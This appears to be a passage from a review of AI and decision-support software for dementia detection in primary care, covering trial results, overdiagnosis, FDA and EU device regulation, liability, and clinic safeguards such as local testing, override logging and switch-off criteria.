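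The 5-Cog test takes five minutes and does not require reading. The patient recalls four pictures, matches symbols to numbers and walks a short distance while a tester measures their speed. The tester then adds the result and a decision tree of recommended next steps to the patient's record, and gives the patient a paper token to remind the clinician to read the entry. Patients in the control group had tests of grip strength and health literacy, and their clinicians received a similar note.

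The main outcome was a composite, which the researchers counted as met if the clinician took any one of several steps within 90 days.

| Step within 90 days | 5-Cog | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the steps below | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| New diagnosis of MCI | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| New diagnosis of dementia | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Laboratory tests | 12.2% | 2.0% |
| Brain imaging | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Specialist referral | 10.0% | 4.7% |
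| New dementia medicine | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The odds of the composite outcome were 3.4 times as high with 5-Cog as in the control group. The difference in new medicines could be due to chance, but every other step became clearly more common, so the result does not depend on one minor item. The same 18 clinicians treated both groups, so what they learned from 5-Cog patients could have improved the care of control patients and made the difference look smaller.

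The accuracy of the extra diagnoses is less certain. The clinicians made them, and no specialist checked them. In the 5-Cog group, clinicians made 56 of the 63 diagnoses on the day of the visit, usually before they could have seen the results of any tests they ordered that day. Verghese and colleagues report that 5-Cog had a sensitivity of 96% against the clinicians' diagnoses, but the clinicians had read the 5-Cog result before they decided. Among 295 patients who later took the MoCA, 5-Cog detected only 70% of those who scored below 17.

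Clinicians' response to negative results is a concern. They took one of the steps for 44% of patients with a positive result but only 1.4% of those with a negative one, even though all the patients had a memory concern. Patients with a negative result were less likely to be impaired, but some clinicians may have taken it as reassurance. The 5-Cog advice was to repeat the test in a year, which would delay help for anyone the test had missed.

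The researchers tested 5-Cog as a package, so nobody knows how much of the effect came from the decision tree and how much from giving clinicians a test result, neither of which needs AI. *Health system outcomes following an integrated intervention to improve detection* (Gaster, Zigman Suchsland and colleagues, 2025) reports on an intervention at 14 clinics that used only training, checklists in the record and examination-room tools. New diagnoses rose from 17.0 to 37.8 per quarter over two years, but the study had no control group, so other changes could have contributed.

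*Improving Early Dementia Detection Among Diverse Older Adults With Cognitive Concerns* (Chalmer, Ayers and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial under way in the Bronx and Indiana. The researchers plan to enrol 6,600 patients at 22 clinics and had enrolled 2,369 by December 2024. They have replaced the walking test with questions about mobility, and the paper token with an alert that interrupts the clinician and links directly to orders for tests and referrals. The main outcome is now the rate of new diagnoses alone, with tests, treatments and referrals as a secondary outcome. The researchers will also estimate the cost of each additional diagnosis.

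### Trials without main results

In *Exposure to clinical decision support and training increases primary care clinician confidence*, JaKa, Rossom and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians in a randomised trial of decision support and training at 38 US clinics. Eight months after the software arrived, only 32% of clinicians in the clinics that had it remembered it, and 65% of those had used it, or about one in five overall. Almost all users said it helped them give better care.

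Clinicians' confidence in managing cognitive impairment rose more in these clinics than under usual care, but their confidence in diagnosing it, including distinguishing types of dementia, did not clearly rise. Confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, since a clinician can become more confident in a wrong diagnosis. The trial's main results, on the number of diagnoses, do not appear to be out yet.

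*Stakeholder-informed pragmatic trial protocol of the TabCAT-BHA* (Bernstein Sideman, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of TabCAT, a ten-minute tablet test, at 26 Kaiser Permanente clinics in Southern California, half of which continue with usual care. The test covers memory, language, planning and mood, and an informant answers a three-minute survey. If impairment is likely, a nurse orders standard blood tests and prepares a CT order for the clinician to approve. The nurse then calls a relative or friend to ask about daily function, uses the findings to make a preliminary classification of MCI or dementia, and sends the clinician a summary with advice on next steps.

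A nurse who asks about daily function would supply the information missing from Mrs A's record. But if the approach works, the trial will not show how much of the effect came from the software and how much from the nurse. The main outcome is the diagnosis rate, and results are due in 2027. The researchers will also check 200 records to see whether clinicians looked for reversible causes and involved a relative or friend.

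*Early Learnings from a Stakeholder-Informed Pragmatic Trial of the TabCAT-Brain Health Assessment* (Nguyen, Langer-Gould and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first 740 assessments classified 80% of patients as having mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Clinicians may have been good at choosing whom to test, or the assessment may label too many people as impaired. Comparing a sample of results with full specialist assessments would help show which explanation is right.

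Patients also have to accept an assessment. eRADAR is a model that uses medical records to identify people at high risk of undiagnosed dementia. *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High-Risk Patients in Primary Care* (Barnes, Karliner and colleagues, 2025) describes trials in two US health systems where some of the highest-scoring patients were invited to a "brain health" visit. Only about 30% of those invited completed one, and completion was lower among older, Black, Asian and Spanish-speaking patients. About half of those who came appeared to have MCI or dementia.

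Barnes and colleagues have not yet reported whether clinicians diagnosed more patients in the invited group. In *Closing the gap in recognizing cognitive impairment*, Lozano (2026) reports that Kaiser Permanente Washington, which ran one of the trials, is already building eRADAR into its record system. Lozano also reports that half of the people with scores in the top 15% had MCI or dementia. That figure applies only to the minority who attended, and they may differ from those who did not.

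### Language models in general primary care

The largest trials of language models in primary care come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the record as the clinician types. Green means no concern, yellow means there is feedback the clinician can choose to open, and red brings up a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

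*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Because the physicians judged only the notes, the tool could have made the same care look better by prompting clinicians to write fuller ones. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

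*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial, which assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Epocrates reports that detecting a modest benefit in a setting like this would take more than 100,000 patients.

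These trials provide little evidence of how accurately a language model would diagnose dementia. Most patients had infections, only 1.5% were over 55, and 14 days of follow-up is too short to show whether a dementia diagnosis was right. Current models are also much stronger than GPT-4o.

The lessons about how to introduce software apply better to dementia care. Clinicians had to open an earlier version of AI Consult themselves and used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the checks automatic. Penda also found that advice came too late if the clinician had already explained the plan to the patient. Late advice would be a worse problem in dementia care, where a clinician may already have told the family that the patient has Alzheimer's disease.

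The largest improvement in Korom and colleagues' study was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. This is encouraging for dementia, because diagnosis depends heavily on when symptoms began and what the patient can no longer do. But Penda had to relax its red warnings about incomplete histories because they appeared too often, and a dementia tool would carry the same risk of alert fatigue.

### Earlier help or overdiagnosis

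An extra diagnosis can be a true case found sooner, which gives the patient time to plan, stop a harmful drug or consider treatment. It can also be wrong, for example because low mood lowered a test score, or accurate but of no benefit to the patient, which is overdiagnosis in the strict sense. The risk of overdiagnosis is greatest with MCI because some people with it never develop dementia. Most of the extra diagnoses in the 5-Cog trial were of MCI.

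Diagnosis codes cannot distinguish these cases. *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment* checked codes and dementia prescriptions against the full records of 525 primary care patients. Of the patients identified this way, 75% had MCI or dementia according to their records, and the method missed 40% of all patients who had either condition. The Indiana trial's combined clinics had about 30 more diagnoses per 1,000 patients than usual care. If 75% of those were correct, about 22 patients would have gained a correct diagnosis and 8 a wrong one. Some of the 22 might have gained only a code, because an alert can prompt clinicians to record a problem they already knew about.

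If Mrs A's clinician had recorded MCI on the day she scored 21, it would have counted as a new diagnosis in both the Indiana and 5-Cog trials, even if nobody ever reviewed her oxybutynin. *Can an EASYcare based dementia training programme improve diagnostic assessment and management* describes an early example of this gap between diagnosis and care. A decision support tool raised the number of dementia diagnoses in general practice, but there was no evidence that care came closer to quality standards.

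There is little evidence about effects on patients' lives. Verghese and colleagues found no clear difference in hospital admissions or emergency visits over 12 months. They also cite an earlier Indiana trial of routine screening in older people, which found no difference in quality of life, mood or use of healthcare after a year. But Boustani and colleagues note that screening in that trial barely changed the rate of diagnosis (3.4% against 3.1%). The trial therefore could not show whether an earlier diagnosis helps. The US Preventive Services Task Force considers the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening people without symptoms.

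A better trial would give a full specialist assessment to a random sample of patients in both groups, whether or not their own clinician had diagnosed them, to find missed cases as well as wrong diagnoses. The specialists would interview an informant, test cognition and daily function, and use biomarkers where the cause was in doubt. They would not know which group the patient was in or what the software had advised.

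Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, used a similar approach at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers wrote a care plan and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians who had seen and treated the same patients compared the plans without knowing which were assisted, and laboratory tests served as a further check. A similar study of dementia would need to run longer, because clinicians often cannot diagnose it in a single visit.

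Specialists should therefore repeat the assessment after clinicians have treated any reversible causes, and again after two or three years. If the software only brings diagnoses forward, the number of diagnoses in the usual care group should gradually catch up. If it never does, the software could be causing overdiagnosis, but usual care could also still be missing half of the people with dementia. The repeated assessments would help to distinguish these explanations. Researchers would also need to measure independence, quality of life, distress and strain on carers, since an earlier diagnosis is useful only if something improves as a result. Because clinicians sometimes accept wrong advice, researchers should also count how often clinicians changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the software's diagnosis.

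### Which of the four tasks the trials tested

The Indiana, 5-Cog and eRADAR trials mainly tested detection, which comes before any of the four tasks. None tested whether software ranks the causes of impairment correctly. In the Indiana trial, a patient whose clinician recorded "Alzheimer's disease" when the real cause was vascular disease would still count as a success.

The trials have only partly tested how well these tools recommend tests. The 5-Cog decision tree led to more blood tests and scans, but the researchers did not judge whether each patient needed them. In TabCAT, nurses order a standard set of tests, and the planned record checks should show how often clinicians look for reversible causes. The only evidence for the Linus Health recommendations is specialists' ratings, as Jannati and colleagues' study included no clinic outcomes.

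No trial in primary care has tested flags for rapidly progressive dementia or for eligibility for anti-amyloid treatment. Flags for rapidly progressive dementia would be difficult to test in a randomised trial, because 10,000 people assessed for cognitive problems might include only about 20 with the condition. Practices could instead record every urgent flag and its outcome, then ask hospitals which patients with the condition had been seen in primary care but not flagged. A trial of eligibility flags is more practical, since roughly one in seven patients in the Swedish primary care study qualified for lecanemab. It would need to count how many flagged patients complete the specialist tests, how many start treatment, and how long everyone else waits for an appointment.

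## Regulation, responsibility and safeguards

In the United States, a developer can sell some of this software without showing the regulator any evidence, because the law does not count all decision support as a medical device. The European Union has no equivalent exemption. In both places, whether a function is regulated as a medical device depends on what it does, so one product can contain regulated and unregulated parts.

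### The four US conditions

Congress created the US exemption in 2016, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A software function is exempt if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
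3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January, makes a minor correction to the 6 January version, which replaced the 2022 guidance. The table compares the four tasks with the examples in the guidance. The right-hand column is an interpretation. The exempt functions must also meet the fourth condition.

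| Function | Closest FDA example | Likely US status |
|---|---|---|
| Rank causes from symptoms and laboratory values | A differential diagnosis that the clinician reviews and finalises | Exempt |
| Rank causes using an MRI or PET scan | Possible diagnoses based on an image | Device |
| Score pen strokes or speech | Analysis of recorded sentences to diagnose bronchitis | Device |
| Recommend tests | A prioritised list of diagnostic tests based on symptoms | Exempt |
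| Flag rapidly progressive dementia | An alarm for stroke or sepsis | Probably a device |
| Match a patient to a drug's label | Matching a cancer patient to the label of a chemotherapy drug | Exempt if it uses written results |

The FDA does not regard a single diagnosis or treatment instruction as a "recommendation" under the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other conditions, the agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of the FDA's examples is software that produces a treatment plan for a patient with diagnosed cognitive impairment. If the same software also analysed PET scans, the FDA would regulate it. The FDA could withdraw this enforcement policy itself, unlike the statute, which only Congress can change.

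To meet the fourth condition, software must provide more information than a list of reasons on the screen. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs, the method, the patients in the data and the validation results. It also recommends that the software show which inputs are missing for the patient. In one FDA example, a mammography follow-up tool trained on 100,000 cases counts as a device because clinicians cannot see its inputs or the main variables behind its advice.

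A rule engine can meet this condition fairly easily, but a language model may not, because the reasons it writes may not be what produced its answer. The FDA mentions AI only as one method a developer might describe, and does not address whether an explanation generated by the model is enough.

The Linus Health tablet test appears to fail the first condition when it analyses pen strokes and speech, but the rule engine that turns a finished result into advice could still be exempt as a separate function. Software that matched a radiologist's written report to an anti-amyloid drug's label could also be exempt, but software that counted microbleeds on the scan itself would be a device. The FDA generally accepts a test result as medical information when clinicians use the test according to its labelling. The Lumipulse p-tau217 blood test is cleared for specialist clinics, so software that used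 its result in general practice might fall outside the exemption.

The urgent flag is the hardest to classify. The FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning when they make critical, time-sensitive decisions. A prompt to phone a neurologist about Mr B the same day seems to support such a decision, although the FDA does not mention rapidly progressive dementia. Developers who want to avoid regulation therefore have a reason to leave out the urgent flag, even though omitting it could do more harm than omitting any other function.

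The exemption covers only advice to professionals. If Ono's planned app showed its list of diagnoses to patients or carers as well as to the physician, that function would count as a medical device.

Lawyers disagree about how far the FDA should go. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports complaints that the 2022 guidance added conditions with no basis in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, make a different criticism, that it is unusual for the agency to make such changes without public comment. The guidance is not binding, so a court could interpret the four conditions differently.

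### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU device law applies to software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) excludes simple record searches and generic treatment pathways, but includes software that analyses information for the benefit of individual patients. Software for any of the four tasks would normally qualify as a medical device, even if a clinician could check every reason for its output. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) explains that under the June 2025 revision, whether software qualifies still depends almost entirely on what the manufacturer claims it does.

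Rule 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in risk class IIa. The class rises to IIb if the resulting decisions could cause serious deterioration, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. On a literal reading, software that flags rapidly progressive dementia could be in class III, because missed encephalitis can be fatal. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess any product in class IIa or above.

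The AI Act adds requirements, including for data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of official guidance, explains that most AI devices that need a notified body count as "high-risk" under the Act, and that this does not change their device class. Manufacturers can cover both the Act and device law in one quality system and one assessment. A rule engine written entirely by people may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, but device law still applies to it.

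The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk requirements for medical devices to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses listed in a separate annex, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027. AI devices already on the market by August 2028 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Replacing a device's language model would probably count as a significant change and end the exemption.

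The AI Act already requires organisations that use AI, including clinics, to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it (European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission's proposed reform of device law would make that law the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026).

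In the United Kingdom, software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device. Great Britain regulates it under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The EU AI Act does not apply to a product sold and used only in Great Britain. NHS clinical safety standards in England require both the manufacturer and the organisation using the software to keep a record of hazards and appoint a clinical safety officer.

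### Who answers for an error

The clinician owes the patient reasonable care, and using software does not transfer that duty to the vendor. A clinic can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failures, such as ignoring a known fault in the software. A vendor can be liable for a defective product or inadequate warnings. More than one of them may be liable for the same injury, and FDA exemption does not protect any of them from a negligence claim.

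Suppose software ranks Alzheimer's disease first for Mrs A and omits her oxybutynin, and her clinician starts donepezil without reviewing her medicines. The clinician could not rely on the software as a defence, because checking medicines is part of an ordinary dementia assessment. The clinic might share responsibility if it knew that medicine lists were not reaching the software, as might the vendor if a programming fault had removed the drug.

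Suppose the software correctly advises an urgent call about Mr B, but his clinician blames anxiety and books a review in a month. Rejecting the advice is not negligent in itself. A court would consider whether a competent clinician with the same information could reasonably have waited, and the speed of his decline would make waiting hard to defend. The family would also have to prove that the delay caused harm. They might succeed if he had autoimmune encephalitis, but would find it much harder if he had Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which no treatment stops.

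The software may also fail to flag the problem. The FDA's description of automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt appeared. A clinician who saw Mr B's decline but waited for a flag would still be responsible for the decision to wait.

The division of liability between clinic and vendor is less settled, and few courts have ruled on AI diagnostic advice. In the United States it depends on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product". The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires an injured patient to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. Some commentators predict that clinicians will accept bad AI advice for fear that a record of rejecting it could be used against them.

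### General chatbots

A clinician can paste Mrs A's history into a general chatbot and get a plausible differential diagnosis. The chatbot will usually not be a medical device if the company does not offer it for medical purposes, however good its answer is. In Europe, a clinic that builds the same chatbot into its dementia assessments may take on some of a manufacturer's duties, because it has given the software a medical purpose.

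The clinician is as responsible for a diagnosis made with a chatbot's help as for any other. But the practice may have no record of what the clinician asked or which model version answered, so it could not investigate an error properly.

To protect privacy, a US practice generally needs a business associate agreement before it gives identifiable records to an outside AI company. European practices need a lawful basis and suitable contracts. Removing the patient's name is not enough if her age, town and unusual history still identify her. Without an approved arrangement, clinicians should ask only general questions, such as which bladder medicines impair memory. A local model like the one in Bonn keeps records inside the organisation, but it still needs access controls and clinical testing.

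### Safeguards before and during use

Few primary care practices could run all these checks alone. A health system or group of practices could share the work, but someone still has to be responsible at each clinic.

**Local testing** checks whether software loses accuracy when it moves to new patients or a different record system. Xue and colleagues' model, for example, did much worse in the Framingham study. The practice first runs the software without showing clinicians its advice, then compares the results with full assessments of a random sample of patients. If the software detects 16 of 20 people with dementia, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. Because small tests can mislead in this way, practices need to pool their results.

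Overall accuracy can hide poor performance in a particular group, so the next step is to compare results by age, sex, ethnicity, language, education and disability. Linus Health's speech recognition, for example, still needs this check for people with different accents or aphasia. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, organisations using high-risk AI may process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Subgroup checks can find gaps in performance, but no trial has shown that they improve dementia care. A clinic that finds a gap needs another way to assess the affected patients until the developer fixes it.

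**Version control.** A model update can change the software's advice overnight, and an outdated guideline can stay in use for years. The software should therefore record which versions of the model, prompt and rules produced each result. After every update, developers should rerun a fixed set of cases, including one like Mr B's, and explain any answers that change. The version records make it possible to trace which patients received which advice, but they don't ensure that the advice was correct.

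The clinic should name someone to receive urgent flags on each working day, with a deputy and a time limit. Even an accurate flag is useless if everyone assumes that someone else has read it, or if clinicians forget the software exists, as many did in JaKa and colleagues' trial. If nobody acknowledges Mr B's flag within an hour, for example, the software should alert the deputy. No dementia trial has tested this arrangement, but the clinic can check it by sending test flags at busy times.

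Clinics also need to log when clinicians override the tool's advice, so that they can check whether the clinicians were right. The log should include accepted recommendations, because some of them will be wrong. A short reason for each override is enough, such as "stopped oxybutynin last year". If several clinicians give that reason, the tool's medication data are probably out of date. Logging helps only if someone reviews the entries. The recorded reasons may also be unreliable, because clinicians may choose the quickest option on a menu instead of the true one.

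**Follow-up of patients without flags.** A clinic that assesses only flagged patients, as in Hammers and colleagues' study, cannot discover whom the software missed. To find out, it can offer full assessments to a random sample of unflagged patients. If none of 100 has dementia, the true rate among unflagged patients is probably below about 3%. Sampling would not work for rapidly progressive dementia because missed cases are too rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 assessments, the flag missed two cases among 9,483 unflagged patients, so a sample of 100 would have only about a 2% chance of including one. To learn of these missed cases, the clinic has to rely on hospitals' reports of confirmed cases.

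**Criteria for switching off.** Without limits agreed in advance, a clinic may keep using faulty software because it has no other plan. The clinic could suspend urgent flags after one fails to reach anyone, or suspend eligibility results when the rules pass their review date. If sensitivity seems to have fallen below an agreed limit, the clinic should investigate, and suspend the function if the fall is confirmed. It should be able to switch off one function while keeping the others, and someone on site needs the authority to do so. There is no direct evidence on which limits work best. Staff need a manual procedure to use when a function is off, and must then contact patients whom the fault may have affected.

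### Consent, privacy and telling the patient

Health services do not usually need separate consent to use a patient's record for her own care. US privacy law permits use for treatment, and European providers usually rely on a legal basis other than consent. Reusing the record to train a commercial model is a different purpose and needs its own legal basis. Patients should know whether software records their voice, who can hear the recording and how long the company keeps it.

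Some software scores people who have never raised a concern about their memory. A patient invited to a "brain health" visit may not realise that a program has estimated her risk of dementia. The invitation should explain this and make clear that she can decline the assessment without losing other care.

Mrs A's MoCA score of 21 does not show that she lacks capacity. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires clinicians to presume capacity and to assess it separately for each decision. She must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate her choice. The clinician should help by giving short explanations and written notes, and by seeing her at the time of day when she is at her best. She may be able to decide about a blood test but need more support to decide about anti-amyloid treatment.

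Mrs A's daughter can give information about her but has no automatic right to see the software's results. The clinician should ask Mrs A what she wants to share. If she lacks capacity for that decision, the law in England and Wales requires the clinician to act in her best interests, taking account of her known wishes. If Mr B does not understand why he needs urgent hospital care, the clinician can arrange it in his best interests without waiting for him to regain capacity.

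The software's suggestion should not enter the diagnosis list until a clinician has confirmed it. This matters especially where patients can read their records online, because Mrs A could otherwise see "Alzheimer's disease, 70%" before anyone had discussed it with her. A dementia label can affect her driving, insurance and confidence.

Rules on disclosing the use of AI vary. Texas, for example, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Clinicians should do so even where no rule requires it. Mrs A's clinician could tell her that a computer program listed Alzheimer's disease as one possible cause, but that her bladder medicine and low mood could also be affecting her memory. The clinician should then ask how much more she wants to know and whether she would like her daughter there. If the suggestion later proves wrong, the practice should correct it everywhere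 it was recorded, including in letters already sent to other clinics.
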